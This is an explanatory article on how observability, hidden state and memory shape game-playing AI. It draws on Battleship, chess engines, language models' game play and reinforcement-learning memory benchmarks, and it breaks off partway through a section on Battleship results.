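# Perfect and Partial Information in Games: What Hidden State Demands of AI Agents

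## What does it mean for a game to be fully or partly observable?

The observability of a game is how much of its current state a player can see. Chess is the usual example of a game with everything in view, because both players see the same board and have watched every move. In Battleship, each player hides a fleet, and the opponent has to infer where the ships are from the results of shots. In most card games, players hold cards that the others cannot see.

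Researchers have been writing game-playing programs for some seventy years, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) names backgammon, checkers, chess, Atari video games, Go, poker and StarCraft as the games that brought breakthroughs. Players can see the full state of the game in checkers, chess and Go, but much of it is hidden from them in poker and StarCraft. That difference changes what a program has to do to play well, and explaining how requires a few terms from game theory and AI research.

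### The rules of Battleship

In Battleship, each of the two players has a ten-by-ten grid and five ships, which cover five, four, three, three and two squares. Under Hasbro's (2014) rules, the players first place their ships in secret, horizontally or vertically, and may not move them once play begins. They then take turns calling out one square. The opponent must answer "hit" or "miss" and, when every square of a ship has been hit, say which ship has sunk. The player who called the square records the answer on a second grid. The first player to sink all five enemy ships wins.

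### State, observation and history

The state of a game is everything about it at a given moment that affects how it can continue. In Battleship, that means the positions of both fleets, every square either player has fired at, and whose turn it is. An observation is what an agent (any player, human or program) sees at a given moment, which may be much less than the state. After a shot, a player may observe nothing new except the word "miss". An agent's history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far, for instance "B4, miss; E5, hit; E6, miss". Game theorists often use "history" to mean the true course of play, including the parts a player did not see. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) follows that usage and calls the player's own record an information state or action-observation history.

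A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes, or the probability of taking each action. A policy that uses only the current observation is reactive, or memoryless. Any other policy needs memory, which is whatever the agent keeps from its history and can use later.

A description of a game counts as a state only if it has the Markov property, which is that also knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), this means that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the current state and the action. The full layout of a Battleship game has this property, because anyone who can see both fleets can predict the result of a shot at E6 without knowing the order of the earlier shots. The word "hit" is not a state, because a player who also remembers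 missing on two of the four neighbouring squares has a better idea of where to fire than one who knows only that the last shot hit.

A game is fully observable when the agent's observation always equals the state. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of training environments for agents, expresses this condition as *O*ₜ = *S*ₜ, where *O*ₜ is the observation and *S*ₜ is the state at time *t*. A game is partially observable when the observation leaves out part of the state that matters for choosing a move.

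An agent that cannot see the state can still work out which states are possible. In Battleship, the five-square carrier can be placed on the ten-by-ten grid in 120 ways, six in each row and six in each column, and the whole fleet can be placed in tens of billions of ways. A miss at E5 rules out every fleet placement with a ship on that square, and a hit rules out every placement without one. The placements consistent with every answer so far make up the player's information set, which is the set of situations the player cannot tell apart given what they have seen and done. In chess, the information set always contains exactly one position.

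An information set identifies which states are possible given the agent's history, and a belief also assigns each one a probability. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once an agent has the correct belief, the rest of its history adds no information about the current state, so beliefs have the Markov property even when observations lack it.

### Two formal pictures

AI researchers usually model a single agent with incomplete observations as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it as a tuple of six items, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, Ω, *O*). For a Battleship player hunting a fleet that the opponent has already placed, the items could be these:

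- *S*, the states: every legal placement of the enemy fleet, combined with every possible set of squares already fired at.
- *A*, the actions: the squares at which the player can fire.
- *T*, the transition function: *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. In Battleship it is always 0 or 1, because the ships stay put and the only change is one more square on the list of shots.
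- *R*, the reward function: *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward. A designer might charge one point per shot, so that the best policy sinks the fleet in the fewest shots on average.
- Ω, the observations: "miss", "hit", and "hit" with the name of a sunken ship.
- *O*, the observation function: *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) is the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′. It too is 0 or 1 here, since the opponent has to answer truthfully.

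Without Ω and *O*, and with an agent that sees *s* directly, this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

A POMDP models only one decision-maker, so an opponent's actions have to go into the transition function as part of the environment. To model several decision-makers, game theorists mostly use the game tree, or extensive form, which dates from 1953. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it. Each node is a state of the game, each branch is an action, and each end point carries the payoffs. A fictitious chance player deals the cards and rolls the dice. When a player cannot distinguish several nodes, those nodes form one information set, and the player must choose a single policy for all of them.

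In the tree for Battleship, the first player places a fleet at the root, which has tens of billions of branches. The second player then places a fleet without having seen the first, so the nodes at the ends of those branches all belong to one information set. Shots then divide that set into smaller and smaller ones. In the tree for chess, every information set is a single node.

POMDPs and game trees are closely related. Kovařík and colleagues take a relative of the POMDP that gives each of several players their own observations, and "unroll" it into a tree by following every possible sequence of states and actions from the start. They also prove the converse, that any game tree comes from some such model, provided that players can keep track of time and nothing forces them to forget. The classical tree loses some information because it groups nodes only for the player who is about to move.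 It doesn't record what the other players learned in the meantime, or which facts all the players know to be shared.

### Perfect information and three neighbouring ideas

A game has perfect information if every player, when moving, knows everything that has happened in the game so far. In *A Course in Game Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) use this distinction to divide their models of sequential play into games whose participants are "fully informed about each others' moves" and games whose participants may not be. Writers often confuse perfect information with complete information, determinism, or perfect recall.

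Complete information means that the players know the rules and everyone's payoffs. Battleship has complete information, because both players know how the game works and what the other wants, but it does not have perfect information, because neither saw the other place the ships. Games with perfect but incomplete information are rarer. One example is a child playing chess against a parent who may be trying to lose. The child sees every move but does not know the parent's payoffs.

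The literature does not consistently distinguish incomplete information from imperfect information. Luo and colleagues use "incomplete information" for partial observability in general and reserve "imperfect information" for contests with an opponent. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a game as having "perfect and complete information" when players observe every node. The confusion is partly understandable, because the economist John Harsanyi found a way to turn incomplete information into imperfect information. His method adds an opening chance move that picks each player's payoffs and reveals them only to that player. Each player then knows the rules of the enlarged game but has not seen the full result of its first move.

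A game is deterministic if it involves no chance. Backgammon is not deterministic, because players roll dice, but it has perfect information by the definition above, because each player moves with full knowledge of every previous roll and move. Some authors exclude it because nobody knows the coming rolls, but that uncertainty is about the future, and the present position is fully visible. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same distinction for the MDP, where an agent may be very unsure what its actions will do but is never unsure what state it is in. In Battleship, all the uncertainty is about the present state. The result of a shot feels random to the player who fires it, but it was settled when the ships were placed before the first turn.

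| Game | Players know all that has happened | Chance during play | Players know the rules and payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Battleship | No | No | Yes |
| Poker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chess against someone who may want to lose | Yes | No | No |

Perfect recall means that a player never forgets what they once knew or did. It concerns a player's own past, so a game can have perfect recall without having perfect information. A poker player, for example, may remember every card and bet they have seen and still not know the opponent's hand. Theorists can define games whose rules force a player to forget, but Kovařík and colleagues observe that nobody could play such a game against real people, since rules cannot make a person forget. They add that a modeller can instead treat forgetting as a property of a particular agent. This view is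 more useful for AI, because a program with a small memory may fail at a game whose rules allow perfect recall.

### What a game can hide

The simplest kind of hidden information is part of the current state, such as the positions of the opponent's ships in Battleship. In rock paper scissors, the opponent's simultaneous move is hidden in much the same way.

A game can also hide information that was once visible. When players discard cards face up, later discards may cover earlier ones, but the covered cards still matter because nobody will draw them again. An agent that saw those cards can remember them. In Battleship, however, an agent cannot rely on memory alone to locate a ship it has never seen, so it has to infer the position.

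Hidden information in a game may or may not be known to another player. Minesweeper is a solitary puzzle with mines hidden under a grid of squares, and no opponent knows where they are. In poker, opponents know their own cards and bet accordingly, so their bets are evidence of what they hold. Kovařík and colleagues distinguish private observations from public ones. An observation is public if everyone receives it and it is obvious to everyone that they all did. Their examples of public observations are speaking aloud to a group and moving a piece on a board. In Battleship, a shot and its answer are public, but the placement of the fleet is private.

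Finally, a player may not know the rules. Someone playing an unfamiliar video game can see the whole screen without knowing what the buttons do or what scores points. In the terms above, this player lacks complete information.

### The same game, seen differently

Observability depends on what the agent sees as well as on the rules, as two chess variants show. In Kriegspiel, players do not see each other's pieces. The game dates from 1899 and grew out of a war game that the Prussian army used for training, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). In Fog of War chess, a popular modern variant, the pieces move almost exactly as in ordinary chess, but players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. How much a player can see changes from turn to turn. According to the same paper, one side often has perfect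 or nearly perfect information for a while and can use it to force an advantage.

In Battleship, the pegs on the target grid show a player every past hit and miss, so the player does not have to remember them. The record is incomplete, though, because the opponent announces which ship has sunk, but the red pegs that mark hits do not show which ones belonged to that ship. This can matter when two ships lie side by side.

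Ordinary chess is also not quite fully observable if the agent sees only a diagram of the pieces, because several rules in the Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) depend on earlier moves. A player may castle, moving king and rook together, only if neither piece has moved before. If the king steps forward and later returns, the diagram doesn't show that the player has permanently lost the right to castle. A pawn that advances two squares can be captured *en passant*, as though it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. In the sample game at the end of the Laws, Black's pawn advances two squares to d5 on the fifth move, and White's pawn on e5 captures it *en passant* on the sixth. If White had waited a turn, the two pawns could have stood on the same squares, but the capture would no longer have been legal.

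Draws can depend on the past too. A player can claim one when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A diagram doesn't show either count, and often doesn't show whose turn it is. FIDE counts two positions as the same only if the same pieces are on the same squares, the same player is to move, and the same moves are possible.

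Chess programs therefore take more than the diagram as input. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) lists the inputs to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself: the last eight positions, along with the side to move, castling rights, repetition counts and a count of moves without progress. According to a later analysis, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the current position with this additional information captures the state fully, and the earlier positions improve play only marginally.

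That is almost right. The one-position version of the input has 21 layers: twelve for the pieces, two for repetitions, one for the side to move, four for castling and two for move counts. None is for *en passant*. The repetition layers also cover only the current position, so they don't show whether the next move will repeat an earlier one and allow a draw claim. Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, has no *en passant* layer either, going by the list of its 112 input layers in *UniMaia* (2026). But its input includes the seven previous positions, and comparing the latest of those with the current position shows whether a pawn has just moved two squares.

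Luo and colleagues equate observation with state, which holds for chess only if the observation includes these extras. Chess still has perfect information, because that depends on what the players have seen, and both have seen every move. Full observability is stricter, since it requires the current view to be enough for an agent with no memory.

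## Why can chess be played from the current position alone?

A chess position, including the details that a diagram leaves out, determines everything that can happen next, and both players know the exact position. A player can therefore analyse any position as a self-contained game, without knowing how it arose.

### Working backwards from the end

Every position in a game like this has a value, which is the result if both players play perfectly from there on. Backward induction finds the value by starting from finished games, whose results are known. One move before the end, the player to move chooses the best available result, and that choice gives the earlier position its value. Repeating the step leads all the way back to the opening position. When one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess, the procedure goes by the name minimax. If *V*(*s*) is the value of position *s* for White,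 then:

- if the game is over at *s*, *V*(*s*) is the result;
- if White is to move, *V*(*s*) is the highest value among the positions White can move to;
- if Black is to move, *V*(*s*) is the lowest value among the positions Black can move to.

Suppose White is considering three moves, and Black has two possible replies to each. The numbers below show White's percentage chance of winning after each reply.

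| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a knight | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Castle | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Capture a pawn | 95 | 30 | 30 |

Black will choose the lower number in each row, so the three moves are worth 55, 40 and 30. White should develop the knight, and the position is worth 55. The pawn capture has the highest average, 62.5, but White would average that only against an opponent who replied at random.

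This calculation doesn't use earlier moves, so a player who always moves to the position with the best value doesn't need to remember them. Earlier moves can still help against an opponent who makes mistakes. If Black's earlier moves looked random, White might reasonably gamble on the pawn. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about predicting human moves, since people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. Its prediction program, Maia-3, therefore takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one.

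Battleship can't be solved one position at a time in this way. For any given placement of the enemy fleet, the best shot is one that hits, but the player has to choose without knowing the actual placement.

### Lookahead and evaluation

Chess is hard even though both players can see the whole board. Most positions have too many continuations for a program to follow them all to the end, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. Its strength therefore depends on how well it looks ahead and how well it evaluates those positions.

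Stockfish, the leading traditional chess engine, saves work with alpha-beta pruning. In the example above, once the program has found that the knight move guarantees White 55, it can reject castling after finding a single reply worth 40 and skip the other reply. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) use Monte Carlo tree search instead. They explore many continuations but spend most of their effort on moves that a neural network rates as promising. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a computer chess rating list in April 2026.

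These are Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available game points, and one rated 400 above should score about 91%. Ratings from different lists or websites are not directly comparable.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) measured how much lookahead adds to a good evaluation. In a tournament between programs, AlphaZero scored 1992 points using only its value network and 2470 when it also ran 400 search simulations per move. Leela's score rose from 2418 to 2858 with the same addition. Lookahead therefore added more than 400 points to each program's score, even though both could already see the whole board.

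### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind mainly wanted to find out how well a program could play chess without search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days.

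They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters. It took a text description of the current position and one legal move, and gave a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, the program ran the network on every legal move and played the one with the highest expected chance of winning. The program is very nearly a reactive policy, as defined earlier.

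The program reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly matching AlphaZero with search. Memorization cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. But its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because humans resign lost positions that programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

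Because the network's input didn't show which positions had occurred before, the network could not detect draws by repetition. The researchers added a check outside the network. If a move would cause a third repetition, the program treated its winning chance as 50%. The program still could not detect a forced repetition several moves ahead.

The program also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five, because both options fell into the top range of winning chances. With no record of its plan, it might keep switching from one winning line to another. Ruoss and colleagues attributed this to missing history too, but more precise values would also solve it. If a mate in three scored higher than a mate in five, a program without memory would keep getting closer to checkmate. They instead had Stockfish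 choose the move when the top five moves all looked certain to win.

Later networks have improved on this one. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes work from the Leela project, whose networks, as Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge, played better than theirs at a similar size and with less computation. Monroe and colleagues developed the Leela design further, so that the network takes each of the 64 squares as a separate unit of input and learns how the squares relate to each other in a given position. This change added more than 100 points to Leela's strength with search, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) further trains a released Leela network of about 191 million parameters to play without search.

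These programs don't search during a game, but their training depended on search. Stockfish searched to produce every label that Ruoss and colleagues used, and Leela's network learned to imitate the results of Leela's own searches. The network may also do some lookahead internally. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of learned planning in an earlier Leela network, although *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences for certain moves can override that planning.

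### Language models in games with nothing hidden

General-purpose language models make mistakes even in much smaller games. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) introduces a test framework called PlyBench and uses it to study nine models at tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four. In the paper's version of Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last stone loses. With perfect play, tic-tac-toe is a draw, the first player wins Connect Four, and the second player wins Nim from the paper's starting piles.

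In tic-tac-toe and Nim, Rada and Lisý measured how often each model chose an optimal move, as determined by minimax, excluding positions where every move was equally good. Against a perfect opponent, the six smaller models did so 88% to 99.5% of the time in tic-tac-toe and 95.5% to 100% of the time in Nim. GPT-5 nano chose optimal moves 88% of the time in tic-tac-toe but still lost 22 of its 100 games. Among the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100 of its tic-tac-toe games, GPT-5.4 drew 96 and GLM-5.2 drew 91. These three played Nim almost perfectly, probably because simple arithmetic on the pile sizes identifies the winning moves without lookahead.

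Connect Four has a much larger game tree and no comparable shortcut. The three strongest models beat a random opponent every time, but each lost all ten games against a Monte Carlo tree search program. They lasted about ten moves on average, whereas the losing side can hold out for twenty against perfect play.

To test whether the models were recalling familiar positions, Rada and Lisý disguised the rules without changing the game tree. In one version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15. Most scores barely changed, and some models played well even when their reasoning rarely mentioned tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý conclude that the main weakness is reasoning about the position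 rather than recall. That conclusion fits the stronger models better than the smaller ones. When the game became a story about jumping across a river, Qwen 3.5's score fell from 95% to 72% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 96% to 70%.

A method called REAPER gave GPT-5 nano a memory. After each game of tic-tac-toe, the model reviewed its moves one by one, so that a good move in a lost game still counted as good. It stored these judgements and periodically condensed them into about twenty general rules. On later turns, it received the rules and the eight stored cases most similar to the current position. After 100 practice games, it drew 86.8% of its games against a perfect opponent, compared with 81.8% with a simpler memory that gave every move in a game the same credit.

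This memory holds lessons from previous games and does not track hidden parts of the current one. Rada and Lisý could store each move with the position where it was played, without the moves before it, because in a fully observable game "a decision's quality depends on the current state, not the path to it". The five-point gain is statistically significant, but it comes from one small model playing a game with few positions. In chess, a position from an earlier game would seldom recur after the opening.

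Language models have improved quickly at chess. In December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) reported that only the most powerful reasoning models could consistently beat an opponent that moved at random, and rated OpenAI's o3 at 758 on a low reasoning setting. That same month, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) found that no leading model could solve as many as 40% of its new puzzles, while the two best of five human testers scored 75%.

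By October 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) had estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 32 games each against chess engines. These ratings are on a different scale from those in *LLM Chess*, so comparing the two sets does not give an exact measure of the improvement. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the newer scale and would be expected to take about 95% of the points against Gemini. In ordinary positions from human games, 11% of Gemini's moves were mistakes, defined as moves that cut the expected chance of winning by at least ten percentage points.

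### When the board arrives as a list of moves

How a program receives the game can change what it has to do. Chess software usually describes a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives this example, for the position after each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares and White has brought out a knight:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2`

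The first part of the FEN string gives the eight rows of the board, starting from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest shows that Black is to move, both sides can still castle in both directions, no *en passant* capture is available, and how many moves have passed. The same opening written as a list of moves is `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`. The list determines the position and, unlike FEN, shows whether any position has been repeated, but the reader has to work out where the pieces stand.

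| What the program receives each turn | What it has to supply itself |
|---|---|
| The position in FEN | A record of earlier positions, to detect repetitions |
| The complete list of moves | The current position |
| Only the opponent's latest move | A memory of the earlier moves, and the current position |

In the second case, nothing is hidden and the difficulty is computational. Only the third case requires the program to have its own memory.

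In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested this computation separately from move choice. They trained small networks on 10 million human games to read a list of moves and give the exact position after each one, including castling rights and move counters. An answer counted as correct only if all 75 of its parts were right. One network was a transformer, which can use all the earlier moves at every step. The other three were recurrent networks, which keep a running summary and update it after each move, as a person might follow a game by moving pieces on a board.

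The recurrent networks did much better at the two smallest sizes, about 3 and 8 million parameters. By about 18 million, there was little room left to improve on human games. When Walker and Lyons used games of random legal moves instead, differences between the networks remained even at the largest size, about 43 million parameters. Human games repeat the same openings and typical arrangements of pieces, so a network can often guess a position it has not tracked correctly, while random games give it much less to guess from.

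For a language model, a list of moves can still be the better input, probably because its training text contains many games written that way. When Ruoss and colleagues tested the older model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, they gave it the full list of moves to reduce hallucinations, following earlier work by Nicholas Carlini. It reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. *LLM Chess* also found that results varied widely with the format of the prompt and conversation.

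Language models make illegal chess moves even when they are given the current position, so an illegal move doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost track of the board. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran chess matches between language models on the data science platform Kaggle. Every turn, each model received the current position in FEN notation and the full list of moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that gave an illegal or badly formatted move had up to three retries, and it lost the game if they all failed. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always averaged more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game, when the models may have been following memorized openings.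 A common error was to leave the king in check.

Bhaskar and colleagues found a more extreme case while building Queen, a small language model that uses the internal calculations of a Leela network and plays at a rating of 2697. Queen was already rated 1782 early in training. They trained another version with a written list of every piece and its square in place of the Leela network, and it lost every game, even though the list contained the same information as the FEN.

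## When does an agent need to remember what it has seen?

An agent needs memory when two situations look the same to it but call for different moves. Researchers call this aliasing. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note that even an agent that knew the best move for every state would not know which move to make, because it could not tell which state it was in.

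Suppose a Battleship player has no pegs to record past shots and hears only the result of the latest one. The player hits a ship at E5, then fires at E6 and misses. The ship must extend in some other direction, so the next shot should go to another square beside E5. A player without memory knows only that E6 was a miss, and would know the same if E6 had been a random shot.

Aliasing does little harm when the situations that look alike mostly have the same best move. In 1994, Michael Littman studied a maze in which an agent sees only which of the eight squares around it are blocked, so many places look the same. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, report that the best memoryless policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal once from each of the 46 starting squares. An agent that always knows its position takes 404, or 3% fewer.

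Loch and Singh also tested a smaller maze where aliasing reduces reward much more. It has 11 squares, and the agent sees only whether there is a wall to its left or right. One square next to a penalty looks the same as two others. Under the best reactive policy, the agent moves north from all three to avoid the penalty, so in the upper left corner it keeps bumping into a wall until a random slip carries it sideways. It earns 0.024 points per step. An agent that also remembers its previous observation can earn 0.1124, and remembering a second past observation does not improve on that. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 reactive policies and all 1,048,576 policies that use two observations, so the difference does not depend on how well an agent learned.

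### The T-maze

The T-maze is a simple test of memory that dates from 2001. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe a version of it in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the reward will be up or down at the far end. Once the agent leaves the first square, it can no longer see the cue. At the junction, it earns 4 points for turning the correct way and loses 0.1 for turning the wrong way.

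The junction looks the same whichever cue the agent saw. Suppose a reactive policy turns up with probability *p*. It is right with probability *p* when the reward is up, and with probability 1 − *p* when the reward is down. Each case occurs half the time, so the overall chance of a correct turn is

½*p* + ½(1 − *p*) = ½.

The *p* cancels out, so no reactive policy can do better than chance. A reactive policy averages 1.95 points, while an agent that remembers the cue always gets 4. The cue is one bit of information, and a longer corridor only means the agent has to remember it for longer.

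### What randomising can and cannot do

Randomising makes no difference in the T-maze, but in other tasks it can stop a reactive agent from repeating the same mistake forever. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example that has two identical-looking states and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a fixed reward and moves the agent to the second state, where B earns the same reward and moves it back. The wrong action in either state brings a penalty of the same size and leaves the agent where it is.

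If the sum is 10 points and the agent makes 100 moves, the totals are:

| Policy | Total after 100 moves |
|---|---|
| See the state and choose the winning action | 1,000 |
| Alternate between A and B | 980 or 1,000, depending on the starting state |
| Toss a coin before every move | 0 on average |
| Always choose the same action | −980 or −1,000, depending on the starting state |

An agent needs memory to alternate between actions, because it has to know which one it took last. Increasing the rewards and penalties widens the main performance gaps between policies without limit, so a randomised reactive policy can be far better than any deterministic reactive one and still far worse than a policy with a single bit of memory.

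Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, note that every finite, fully observable MDP has an optimal policy that is both reactive and deterministic, whereas the best reactive policy for a POMDP generally involves randomness. In a three-state example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), the best reactive policy chooses one of its two actions about 39% of the time. But *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites experiments that cast doubt on whether randomised policies usually outperform deterministic ones in practice.

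Littman proved that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even the best reactive policy may perform poorly. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent looking for a printer would need infinitely many steps on average under any deterministic reactive policy.

Aliasing can also interfere with learning. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one. Singh and colleagues describe two situations that lead to what looks like the same next state, although only one situation reliably leads to a reward. An algorithm that looks one step ahead gives both situations the same value.

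Loch and Singh avoided much of this problem with an algorithm that passes credit for a reward back over many earlier moves. In a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors, their well-trained reactive agent reached its goal in 77% of trials. Two earlier methods that used memory to estimate the agent's position succeeded in 44.6% and 58.6%, but these methods were approximations. Memory would not handicap an ideal agent, since it can always ignore what it remembers.

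### Ways to supply memory

An agent with limited memory can be treated as a reactive agent, one that chooses each move from its current observation alone, if the contents of its memory count as part of that observation. The designer then has to decide what the memory should hold.

The simplest way for an agent to remember is to keep its last few observations, which researchers call frame stacking. A single frame of an Atari video game shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play dozens of Atari games between 2013 and 2015, therefore took the last four frames as input. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) describes a 2015 successor, DRQN, which saw one frame at a time and used a recurrent network instead of stacking frames. It matched DQN's performance and coped better when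 observations were incomplete.

A four-frame stack is no use in a T-maze with a ten-square corridor, because the cue drops out before the agent is halfway along. A longer stack would work, but most of it would hold identical views of the corridor. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) introduces Adaptive Stacking, in which the agent learns which observations to keep. On several T-mazes, the method matched agents whose memory held exactly what they needed, and it used far less memory than an ordinary stack would.

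A recurrent network keeps a running summary of past observations, so it doesn't discard them at a fixed age. A common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), calculates at every step how much of the old summary to keep. But the network has to learn to keep a cue in the summary when the cue won't affect any reward until much later.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested how much the recurrent part of a network needs to be trained. They left it at its random initial values and trained only the layers around it. In one task, the agent saw a single bit, then a series of blank observations, and finally had to report the bit. Both trained and untrained GRUs succeeded every time at delays of up to 128 steps. With a simpler recurrent unit, the LRU, the limit was 512 steps with training and 256 without.

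The untrained networks also did well on four tasks with image input, including a version of Battleship that showed only the current square. The untrained LRU averaged 0.694 across the four and the trained one 0.624, though with only five training runs each. A randomly connected network can apparently hold a lot of usable information, so much of what an agent has to learn is how to read it. This may not be true of every kind of memory, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with untrained recurrent networks failed at counting tasks.

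Transformers can use past observations directly, without having to compress them into one summary, but only those within a limited window. A variant called Transformer-XL can use information from further back because it stores calculations from earlier stretches of the game.

Finally, designers who know which past information matters can record it themselves. The castling rights in a FEN string and the pegs in Battleship are both summaries of this kind. Tao and colleagues point out that this takes human effort for every new environment.

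An agent that is given its history may not learn to use it. In one experiment in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026), agents that received the last 32 observations did no better than agents that received only the latest one, even though the 32 observations contained enough information to estimate the hidden part of the state. The results did change with a training setting that controls how far the algorithm relies on actual later rewards rather than on its own estimates. The benefit of giving an agent several recent observations at once, known as frame stacking, varied between implementations, so this result is a reason for care in training and does not show that frame stacking is useless.

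### Testing whether memory helps

If an agent with memory outperforms one without, memory is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the right one. Tao and colleagues, at Brown University and UC Berkeley, built a set of test environments called POBAX to separate the effect of memory from other influences. They use Battleship to explain the idea, with three views of the same game:

- The agent sees only whether its last shot hit.
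- The agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses.
- The agent sees the grid and the ships.

The second view adds only information that an agent with a good memory could have kept from the first. This version of the game does not announce sunken ships, so the grid records everything the agent has learned, which gives the second view the Markov property. The third view adds information that memory could not provide.

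Tao and colleagues call an environment *memory improvable* if agents that receive more information about the state outperform agents that receive less, with other factors roughly equal. The agent with only the basic observations sets a floor for performance, and the better-informed agent sets a ceiling. An agent with memory gets the basic observations, and its performance relative to these two bounds indicates how well it makes up for what it cannot see. If the extra information doesn't improve performance, the environment is a poor test of memory.

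They also wanted to cover more ways of hiding information than earlier benchmarks, many of which only added noise or removed a few measurements. They distinguish eight kinds of partial observability, which can overlap:

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Accurate measurements | Balancing a pole with unreliable sensors |
| Visual occlusion | A view of things that are distant or blocked | Finding a way through a maze |
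| Object uncertainty and tracking | The condition or location of objects | A rover testing which rocks are worth sampling |
| Spatial uncertainty | Its own location, or a map | Exploring a maze from a first-person view |
| Moment features | Either positions or velocities | Controlling a robot from joint speeds alone |
| Unknown opposition | The policies of other agents | Multiplayer games |
| Episode nonstationarity | What has changed since the last episode | A maze with a new start and goal each time |
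| Needle in a haystack | A long, arbitrary sequence shown earlier | Repeating a shuffled deck of cards backwards |

The POBAX tasks cover five of these. Tao and colleagues left out unknown opposition, which they considered a subject for multi-agent benchmarks, and needle-in-a-haystack tasks, which test only how long an agent can remember. They also doubted that noisy features give a useful signal, since agents without memory do well on such tasks. They classified Battleship under spatial uncertainty and episode nonstationarity because the program places the ships at random in each game and there is no opponent.

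### How agents with memory played Battleship

The POBAX version of Battleship has a ten-by-ten grid and four ships, which cover five, four, three and two squares. The agent loses one point per shot and gains 100 when it has hit every ship square. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score 86. An agent that fired at random without repeating a square would need about 94 shots on average and score about 6.

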